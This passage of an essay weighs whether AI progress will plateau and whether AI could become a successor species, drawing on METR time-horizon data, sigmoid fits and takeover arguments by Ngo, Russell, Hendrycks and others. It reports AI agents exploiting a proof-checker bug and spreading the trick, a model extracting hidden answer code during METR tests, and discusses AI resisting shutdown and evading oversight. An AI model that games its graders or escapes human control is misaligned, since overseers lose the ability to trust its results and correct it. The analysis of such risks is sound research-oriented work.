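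This theoretical result is much weaker evidence about machines anyone could build. The simplest of these algorithms need extremely fast growth in computing power to make steady gains in intelligence, and a limited energy supply matters most when computing needs grow that fast. There is also a dispute about whether an average over all computable worlds is the right measure of success in ours. An agent could raise its score by doing better in environments nobody will ever encounter, yet be no better at running a country.

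### What even an ideal reasoner can't do

Some problems would stay hard for any reasoner. A puzzle with n switches has 2^n possible settings. If the only way to solve it is to try them all, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more switches in the same time.

Chaos limits prediction in a similar way, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, and measuring it a million times more accurately extends it by only about 40. A mind far more capable than ours might forecast the weather only slightly better than we do, and the same could be true of economies and wars.

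Experiments can also take time that more thinking won't reduce. A drug trial that follows patients for ten years takes ten years, unless someone can simulate human bodies accurately enough to replace it. Building a factory or a telescope also takes time.

These limits rule out an all-knowing machine, but they apply to people at least as strongly. They could keep people ahead of AI only if people were already close to them, and chess suggests that people are not. No conceivable computer could search every possible game, so perfect play is out of reach, but chess programs that use approximations still outplay every human. Genewein and colleagues point out that often the only way to know how good an approximation can be is to find it and run it, so proofs that a problem is hard are little help in predicting what AI will achieve in practice.

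The limits reduce the advantage that greater intelligence gives. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game. A chess champion who starts without a queen may lose to a good club player, and a superintelligent machine that starts without factories or power stations might lose to people who have them.

### Advantages of digital systems

Genewein and colleagues argue that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if AI systems work in groups. They list six advantages that grow with computing power. AI systems can take in and produce information faster, think faster, and hold more in memory. They can also move to better hardware, make exact copies of themselves with all their memories, and pass what they learn directly to other copies. Faster computers help people too, but don't improve their brains.

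The list supports Harris's point that AI could overtake people even if no single system were cleverer than a person. If computing power keeps growing, people could run millions of human-level systems at high speed and divide large problems among them. Genewein and colleagues set a demanding standard for superintelligence. It must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. However, they allow the experts only the technology of 2010, and people who can use today's AI would be harder to beat.

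It isn't clear that a million copies of an AI system would be much cleverer than one. Human organisations benefit from combining people with different skills and experience, while identical copies may share the same blind spots. Genewein and colleagues treat as an open question which tasks large groups of AI systems would do better than their individual members. The ability to copy AI strongly supports the claim that it could do more work than people, but gives weaker support to the claim that it could solve problems no person can.

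### Limits of one approach

Ord distinguishes a limit on intelligence itself, which would apply to every possible machine, from limits that could stop progress much earlier. The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and the best neural network may fall far short of the best algorithm for the same computer. Training data may lack knowledge that people have but can't put into words. Growth could also stall because of flaws in the system it started from.

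Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow or stop progress beyond human-level AI: a shortage of data, rising costs, the limits of neural networks, the growing difficulty of research, the "abstraction barrier", the problem of evaluating superhuman systems, and a deliberate slowdown. Several could take effect near the human level because today's AI learns so much from people.

Data is the most familiar limit. AI companies may run out of high-quality human text this decade, and systems trained naively on their own output can get worse. A more careful method is to have a system use extra computation to improve its answers, then train the next system on the improved versions. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go in roughly this way, but many tasks, unlike these games, have no clear win or loss to learn from.

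Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report, proposed the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained on human work may recombine human concepts without being able to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern AI system trained on a vast amount of text containing only the science from before Newton would reason its way to general relativity. This is an intuition about an experiment that nobody has run, and people also needed centuries of observation to develop the theory. A fairer test would let the AI system do experiments too. Still, if the barrier is real, or if Deutsch is right that creating explanations is a separate ability, each system could remain near the human level.

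Evaluation is a more practical problem. To improve a system, developers have to tell better results from worse ones, and this gets harder once the people grading the system's work can no longer fully understand it. Automated graders have flaws that AI can exploit. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. Training on such scores would make AI better at cheating rather than at mathematics. Proof checkers can be repaired, but a reliable grader for long-term policy or original science is much harder to build.

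Other frictions look more like delays. More researchers can offset falling research productivity, and Genewein and colleagues argue that an AI company with enough computers could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours or weeks. They also report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods aren't enough for human-level AI without additions such as the ability to keep learning after training. That would prevent human-level AI only if nobody found those additions or a different method.

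A permanent ceiling at or below the human level would require every workable approach to fail there, and physics provides no reason to expect that. A brain fits inside a skull and runs on 20 watts, while a data centre can fill several buildings and use a gigawatt, which is fifty million times as much power. It would be a remarkable coincidence if no thinking machine could make use of more space or power than a brain has. This doesn't mean that anyone will find the right software, or that adding computing power will keep increasing capability enough to surpass people and all their institutions. If AI stops short of that, the likely causes are missing ideas, poor feedback, a lack of money or a decision to stop.

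## Measured growth in AI and in earlier technologies

Physics allows for machines well above human level, but it can't show whether AI is on its way there. The best evidence for that is how AI has improved so far. Extrapolating from past growth is risky, though. Some forecasters expected growth to continue just before it stopped, and others kept predicting a slowdown that didn't come.

### Four earlier curves

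The airspeed record rose for decades and then stopped rising, as the blogger Scott Alexander notes in his May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. There were three or four generations of engine, including propellers and turbojets, and each improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and the record has stood since 1976. Alexander says this is because nobody had enough economic reason to develop anything faster. Faster flight was physically possible, since rocket planes, which don't count for the record, had already flown about twice as fast in the 1960s.

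The International Energy Agency projects solar construction in its annual *World Energy Outlook*, and the researcher Auke Hoekstra compared its old projections with what was built. In Alexander's retelling, the agency predicted every year that installations would level off, but they kept growing at the same rate.

The United Nations has made a similar mistake about birth rates. In countries where the rate was falling steadily, its projections repeatedly showed the decline slowing from about the date they were made, but the real rate kept falling. Birth rates can't fall below zero, so the decline has to slow eventually. Alexander thinks this may have happened last year in South Korea, while rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling.

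World population is a clear example of a long trend that broke. Heinz von Foerster's 1960 model, a hyperbolic curve fitted to about two thousand years of population estimates, reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A later version by the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner divides 200 billion by the number of years left until 2025. This gives 4 billion people for 1975, which is almost exactly right, but 8 billion for 2000, when there were about 6 billion, and 40 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. Growth probably accelerated for so long because more people produced more inventions, which allowed more people to survive. The acceleration ended in the 1960s and 1970s as families had fewer children, and von Foerster's curve failed within about fifteen years of publication.

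### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is probably the best-known measure of AI progress. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then runs AI systems on the same tasks and fits a curve to each system's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent. It measures how hard a task the system can do, not how long the system takes, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

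The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) repeated the measurement for 14 models with a larger set of 228 tasks. These are some of the results:

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
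| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

The doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If growth were levelling off, doublings would have taken longer in recent years. The exact figures depend on the choice of tasks, however. With the old tasks, the doubling time was considerably longer, at 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024.

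METR warns that its measurements become unreliable for the strongest models. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it included a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. If a system succeeds at nearly every task, the results give little evidence of how long a task would have to be for the system to fail half the time.

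Noise in the task lengths is another source of error. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says that this noise probably inflates the horizons of the best models. By one estimate, the true values are about 30 percent lower, though the correction could be anything from 0 to 60 percent. A 30 percent reduction is only about half a doubling, or roughly two months of progress at the recent pace. Cheating is a harder problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests or broke their rules more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these cases.

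*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

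*METR Time Horizons*, an earlier post on the January figures, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so if Faisal's figure is right, growth hadn't slowed by November 2026, though the forecast also allows for a slowdown in 2027.

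### An index and a saturated test

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many standard AI tests into one score. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The score on OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on OpenAI's figures.

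The index rises by a roughly constant number of points each year while the time horizon keeps doubling, but the two largely show the same progress on different scales. Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that each doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon corresponded to a gain of about five points on the index. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points it would double every 3.7 months, close to what METR measures directly. Neither scale settles how fast AI is actually improving because, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, no existing measure guarantees that each additional point means the same amount of improvement.

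Progress may also be speeding up because AI helps with AI research. METR investigated this inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

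The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that takes METR's result very seriously, grants that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that computing power for training hadn't started to grow faster, but that is only one of the inputs. A doubling in the speed of progress is plausible on this evidence, but it is far less certain how much of it came from AI.

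Some tests have stopped being useful because AI has nearly reached the top score. The best AI system solved about 5 percent of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems. Because no score can exceed 100 percent, a graph of these scores would look like a logistic curve reaching its ceiling even if AI capability were still growing.

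A saturated test hides further progress. Suppose one system fails one such problem in a hundred and another fails one in a million. On a test of 43 problems, the weaker system gets a perfect score about two times in three, and the stronger one almost always does. A single run would usually show no difference, although the weaker system makes 10,000 times as many mistakes.

### Tests and real work

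In some respects, METR's tasks are easier for AI than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, a computer can score them, and they require no knowledge of earlier conversations or of an employer's existing code. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of an automatic check.

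The November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, AI models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so progress in coding and mathematics may be weak evidence of progress in choosing a research direction or running an institution.

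Naam compares the benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real research tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. The horizon he derives from the capabilities index is 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend from June to October 2026.

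Naam's finding about growth matters more to the slow-growth argument than the size of the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if performance on real work improved as fast as performance on benchmarks, it would be only a year and a half behind. If it improves more slowly, the gap keeps widening, and nobody can use the benchmarks to estimate when AI will reach a given level on real work.

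OpenAI's data show rapid improvement but are hard to interpret. iXBT reports that the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring the training of models to 25 percent for writing the code that runs them for users. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models got better. If researchers give a better model harder work, its success rate can stay flat while its ability rises.

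### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They used the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art on its original 170 tasks, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They then fitted this curve:

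h = γ σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is a model's release date and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The ceiling is γ, while δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and turning point. The fit put the turning point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which counts a 20 percent error equally for every model. In minutes, a 20 percent error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, counts about a thousand times as much as the same error for GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes. The sigmoid therefore fits the last few models closely but is barely influenced by the earlier ones, which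 are the main evidence for a long exponential trend.

Ge and colleagues also propose a model with two parts:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" ability comes mainly from a language model's initial training on large amounts of data. "Reasoning" is the improvement from training the model to work through problems step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Each follows its own logistic curve. In the fit, the turning point is November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning took off just as base ability was flattening, so the two together looked like a single exponential.

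Ge and colleagues prove that if any number of technologies follow logistic curves that start at evenly spaced times and multiply each other, the product grows roughly exponentially until the last curve starts to flatten, then levels off. The airspeed record had a similar history, as each type of engine took over from the last. In this model, future growth depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives in time, and they say that judging this requires knowledge of the field.

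Their stated aim was only to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. They describe their method as "a compelling alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal" and call continued exponential growth plausible.

Later models did not follow the sigmoid. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling when its growth starts to slow, and the best models in the data had horizons of around 100 minutes in mid-2025, so the ceiling must have been roughly 200 minutes. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the original tasks in December 2025, though with a confidence interval of 110 to 1,268. Ge and colleagues' data didn't include that model. Alexander gives the paper first place in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" and reproduces a chart that compares its curve with the next model released. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview had reached four hours at 80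 percent success by early 2026, which is above the implied ceiling even by a stricter standard.

The two-part model did better for a while because it closely matched METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, until July 2026 and flattened only after that. But METR's trend was also too slow. Starting from 173 minutes in November 2025, it gives a little over seven hours in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra appeared. Faisal's figure of about a work week is several times that. The comparison is rough because his figure comes from a new set of tasks, but it would have to be very wrong to be consistent with a plateau.

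### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

The failure of one sigmoid doesn't show that growth is exponential, because an exponential and the early part of a logistic curve are almost identical. Logistic growth follows the rule

dA/dt = rA(1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below it. The only difference from exponential growth is the factor 1 − A/K. At 1 percent of the ceiling, growth is 1 percent slower than exponential, and at half the ceiling it is half as fast. Suppose that capability starts at 1 and at first doubles every year:

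| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

Someone who measured 31 in year 5 would infer a ceiling of 1,000, but someone who measured 32 would infer no ceiling. METR's intervals are far wider than that 3 percent difference, and METR itself says that small differences in its measurements can lead to very different ceilings.

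METR also rejects a logistic fit because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but this rules out only a ceiling close to the present level. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, about 20 percent either side of its estimate. Logistic growth is 20 percent below the exponential rate when capability is at a fifth of its ceiling. A ceiling five times today's level could therefore easily go unnoticed, and at the current pace AI would reach it within about a year.

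The case for a low ceiling therefore has to rest on something other than the graph. The post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that growth will flatten around the human level, "give or take a magnitude", because AI learns from a stock of human knowledge and new knowledge requires slow experiments. A commenter agreed that the curve would be a sigmoid but expected it to level off far above the human level, partly because people learn from much less data than AI does, which shows that better algorithms exist. The post is right that a single constraint is enough to stop exponential growth, but that constraint could take effect when AI is already well above the human level.

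### Alexander's rule

Alexander says the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what causes it. For example, a forecaster who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can predict when the epidemic will slow. For trends nobody understands, he suggests "Lindy's Law", the rule that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current AI trend from 2019, making it seven years old, and gives it a 22 percent chance of ending within the next two years.

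The calculation assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random point in its life. It ends within two years if its total length is less than nine years, which means that we are seeing it in the last two-ninths of its life. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent. More generally, a trend that has lasted t years has a chance of t/(t + s) of lasting another s years. The even-odds point is another seven years. (Alexander calls this the average, but under this formula the average is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long.)

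The rule's probabilities always match how often its predictions come true, provided it is applied at random moments in a trend's life. For example, at any point in a trend that lasts 90 years, the rule gives a 22 percent chance that the trend will end before its age grows by another two-sevenths. This is true only during the last 20 years, which are two-ninths, or about 22 percent, of the trend's life. The fraction is the same for a trend of any length.

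But people write about a trend when it is doing something striking, rather than at a random moment, and that may well be near its end. In 1960, von Foerster's curve had fitted about 1,960 years of data, so the rule would have given it less than a 1 percent chance of failing within fifteen years, but it did fail. This doesn't refute the rule, since unlikely events sometimes happen, and people remember this curve because it failed. Alexander's examples have the opposite bias, because he collected cases in which forecasters expected an end too early. A fair test would need a large sample of trends chosen without regard to how they turned out.

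The answer also depends on when the trend began. If it began in 2012, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests, the chance that it ends within two years falls to 12.5 percent. If we count only the faster growth since 2024, the chance is 50 percent. The rule doesn't determine which trend to count.

Over long periods, the rule weakens the argument from slow growth. A seven-year-old trend has about a 6.5 percent chance of lasting another century and a 0.7 percent chance of lasting another thousand years. Progress in computing as a whole, which is about 80 years old, has a 44 percent chance of lasting another century. The end of a trend might only mean that growth slows, so these aren't the odds that AI stops improving. Still, Alexander says that anyone who claims AI will never reach some worrying level must explain why the trend should stop first. The same standard applies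 to those who say AI will inevitably reach that level, who must explain why the trend should last until then.

### Scaling laws with a floor

Growth can level off on one measure and continue on another. Developers train language models to predict the next piece of a text, and the loss measures how badly a model does this, so lower is better. As they use more computing power, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve known as a scaling law:

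loss = E + aC^(−b)

C is the computing power used for training, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from earlier models. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. It depends on how predictable the text is and is unrelated to human-level performance.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that E is 1.7, a is 1 and b is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in computing power then halves the distance to the floor. Suppose also that the model does long tasks one step at a time, that a single mistake ruins the task, and that the rate of mistakes falls in proportion to that distance:

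| Computing power | Loss | Mistakes per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 1% | 69 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 0.5% | 138 |
| 100 | 1.95 | 0.25% | 277 |
| 1,000 | 1.83 | 0.125% | 554 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.72 | 0.016% | 4,436 |

Over the last thousandfold increase in computing power, the loss barely changes as it approaches a limit, but task length rises eightfold and isn't approaching one. Ge and colleagues cite a study of this effect by Sinha and colleagues, which showed that shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can produce exponential growth in task length.

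The result depends on the assumption about mistakes. If one step in a thousand fails for a reason that more training can't fix, such as the lack of an ability the model can't learn from text, no amount of computing power gets the model past 693 steps. The scaling law describes only the loss, so it can't show whether such a limit exists. Even without one, each doubling in this example takes ten times as much computing power, so growth runs into the limits on chips and electricity.

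### Slow growth from today's level

Recent progress has been fast, which helps the slow argument because AI has less far to go. Suppose that the best systems can now do tasks that take a person 40 hours. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, which is 11 doublings away. Ten years of work by 10,000 experts is 22 doublings away. How long these take depends on how quickly the doublings slow down:

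| Pattern of growth | Time for 11 doublings | Time for 22 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 3.6 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Each takes 20 percent longer than the last | 9.6 years | 81 years |
| Each takes twice as long as the last | 614 years | 1.3 million years |

The last row shows linear growth, in which the horizon gains 40 hours every 3.6 months. In the middle row, progress slows greatly, but the horizon still covers the work of 10,000 experts within a lifetime. A ceiling at any point along the way would make all three rows wrong, and past growth can't rule one out.

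The table also assumes that the time horizon is the right measure. METR counts only tasks that nobody could easily split into independent pieces, and ten years of work by 10,000 people may not be a single task in that sense. More importantly, nearly all the evidence for fast growth comes from work that a computer can check. If AI improves much more slowly at judgement, that slower rate determines when AI passes the human threshold, and nobody has yet measured it for long enough to know the shape of the curve.

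Fast growth also does not show that growth will last. AI has improved while companies rapidly increased their spending on computing power and researchers, and nobody has observed how it improves when those inputs are constant. Growth can slow or stop without reaching a physical limit. Airspeeds stopped rising when nobody would pay to develop the next engine, and population growth slowed when families had fewer children.

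## From greater capability to succession

Suppose that AI has passed the human threshold and now outperforms people, along with their tools and institutions, at what keeps them in control. People could still be running the world. AI becomes a successor species only if four more things are true:

- AI systems can keep themselves running and build more of themselves without people.
- They pursue aims that people didn't set.
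- Those aims require resources or powers that people also want.
- People can't stop them, or don't want to.

Hardware makes self-maintenance difficult. Copying a program takes seconds, but the copy needs a computer, and computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Making chips requires specialised factories, which depend on mines, chemical plants, ships and power stations. If even one essential step requires people, the machines still depend on them. If each generation of machines could build only 90 percent of its own replacements, 1,000 machines would fall to about 350 after ten generations. AI could pay or persuade people to do the missing work, but it would then be like Butler's machines, which ruled people while relying on them for repair and reproduction.

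Aims matter because if AIs ran every factory and ministry exactly as people wished, people would still be directing the future. The AIs' aims could come to differ from people's because training went wrong or because someone deliberately freed them from human control. Even then, people would have little to fear if those aims didn't involve anything people use or decide.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that human extinction doesn't follow directly from advanced intelligence. For AI that acts by itself, they also consider its autonomy, access to the outside world and ability to keep operating, and the weakness of people's safeguards. They point out that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole path. If each of these four conditions had a 70 percent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were met, the chance of all four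 being met would be 24 percent.

However, slow growth leaves a lot of time for the conditions to be met. Unlimited time makes succession inevitable only if the risk doesn't shrink too fast. If the chance of succession were 10 percent in every century, the chance of it happening within ten centuries would be 65 percent, and would approach certainty over time. But if people got better at preventing it, so that the chance halved each century, the chance of it ever happening would be only about 19 percent.

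### Ngo's second species and Russell's gorillas

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, argues that people control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AI becomes better than people at these tasks and doesn't want to obey them, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. His argument has four premises:

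1. People will build AI that is much more intelligent than they are.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. They will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

Growth in capability directly supports only the premise that AI will be much more intelligent than people. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo says he is most confident in this premise and least confident that AI systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. He also concedes that humans owe their success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence. An AI system could plan much better than any person without having goals of its own.

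Ngo claims that there is a significant chance of succession unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, not that it is inevitable. He thinks that whether misaligned AI takes control depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can understand and constrain it, and how well they cooperate. Slow growth gives people more time to find faults and agree on rules, although it also gives them more time to become dependent on AI.

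The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar comparison in *Human Compatible* (2019). Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, which includes a longer version of the passage, explains that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what people allow them. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

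Gorillas illustrate succession without extinction. They still exist, but their survival depends on human decisions. The comparison is weaker as a prediction, because people start with far more control over AI than gorillas ever had over humans. People design and train AI systems and own the power stations they run on.

AI Impacts lists other weaknesses in arguments from the animal kingdom. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it isn't clear that they dominate moths in any sense. Human dominance may come more from shared knowledge than from individual intelligence, which is close to Vinding's point about culture and tools.

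AI Impacts also quotes Bostrom's reply to the idea that people could just switch AI off. He asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals hadn't switched off humanity, and answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them. This is a reason to expect that an AI system that resists shutdown would be hard to switch off, but it doesn't show that AI will resist.

### Does intelligence lead to dominance?

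Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, argued that greater capability does not lead to succession. In his view, people want to dominate because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have similar drives, but orangutans, which are clever but not social, do not. Even among people, the most intelligent aren't usually in charge, and many leaders have cleverer staff who have no wish to replace them. LeCun expects engineers to design AI to be like such staff. It would surpass people in intelligence, but people would still set the agenda and so remain the dominant species.

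LeCun is right that a desire for power doesn't automatically come with intelligence, and Ngo's concession about human drives supports him. But AI could seek power without any drive to dominate. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that a system may do its task better if it has more resources, keeps running and has more freedom to act. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

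The comparison with loyal staff is also limited because staff depend on their employer for pay, can be dismissed, and mostly share their employer's basic human needs. Even so, some dictators began as trusted subordinates. LeCun's claim that AI will stay subservient describes a goal for its designers, and he did not explain how they would achieve it in systems much more intelligent than they are. He gives good reason to doubt that succession is inevitable but much less reason to think that people can rule it out.

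### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Another objection is that species with conflicting interests often live alongside each other. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among their young, even though the wolves could easily eat them. Biologists suspect that the wolves scare off other predators, while the monkeys make it easier for the wolves to catch rodents. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops. AI might cooperate with people for similar reasons, for instance by using their hands and senses instead of building robots.

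Species can also avoid each other. A diver who meets a jellyfish usually swims away, because eradicating jellyfish would be far more trouble than it is worth. Building new power stations might likewise be an easier way for AI to get more energy than fighting people for theirs. Indifference is even more common than avoidance. People barely notice most plankton, for example. More capable AI would be better at fighting people, but also at cooperating with them and finding resources elsewhere. Greater capability alone therefore doesn't make conflict more likely than peace.

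Each kind of peace depends on trade-offs that can change, which weakens this objection. People protect bees because they have no cheap replacement for them. Jellyfish are safe partly because people have little use for the space they occupy. People have also wiped out rainforest species they felt no hostility towards, just by clearing land. An AI population that left people alone when it was small might not be able to avoid them once it needed half the planet's land.

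Peaceful coexistence also doesn't rule out succession. A domestic cat may live more comfortably than a wild one, but its owner decides where it lives. If AI kept people because they were useful, or ignored them, they could live well without any say in the long-term future. Examples of peaceful coexistence therefore count more strongly against extinction than against succession.

### Selection among AI systems

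Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems may develop dangerous aims even if nobody intends it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that natural selection isn't limited to living things. It requires only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- **Variation:** AI systems differ, because companies, armies and individuals want them for different purposes.
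- **Retention:** new systems resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and designs.
- **Differential fitness:** some systems spread more than others, because people copy the most successful ones.

Hendrycks expects competition to favour AI systems that spread in ways that harm people. For example, one company might tell its AI system never to break the law, while a rival tells its own not to get caught breaking it. The rival's system has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. Competition also pushes companies to remove human oversight when it slows them down. Eventually, AI systems will design their successors, and people will have little influence over the goals of those successors.

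This argument applies to slow growth because selection depends on the number of generations rather than on rapid gains in capability. If one AI system in 1,000 is selfish, and selfish systems leave 1 percent more copies per generation than the others, the selfish ones will be in the majority after about 694 generations. That takes nearly seven centuries if a generation lasts a year, but 58 years if it lasts a month. But if people found and removed just 2 percent of the selfish systems in each generation, selfish systems would become rarer.

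Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly, for behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He says that AI that leaves a person jobless is often selfish in this sense. The definition could also cover ordinary machinery, such as a combine harvester. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument with an example closer to succession, in which AI systems help people develop more intelligent but less understandable systems, which reduces people's control.

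The main objection is that people choose which AI systems to copy, so selection could favour systems that are good for them. Farmers have bred cattle for thousands of years without losing control of them. Hendrycks himself gives the example of web browsers, which improved as users abandoned slow and insecure ones. He replies that a system can also spread by only appearing useful, and that competing companies may copy systems that are bad for people in general. He also concedes that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

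Whether selection leads to succession therefore depends on who does the selecting. As long as people control the computers and can tell helpful systems from harmful ones, selection among AI systems resembles breeding. Selection becomes much more dangerous if AI systems choose their own successors, or if competition leaves people with no real choice.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI system deliberately seeking power. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Both also depend on people's work. Companies need workers, whose wages buy what companies make. States need taxes and soldiers, so they have reason to keep citizens healthy and reasonably content. If AI does the work, companies and states lose much of their reason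 to serve people.

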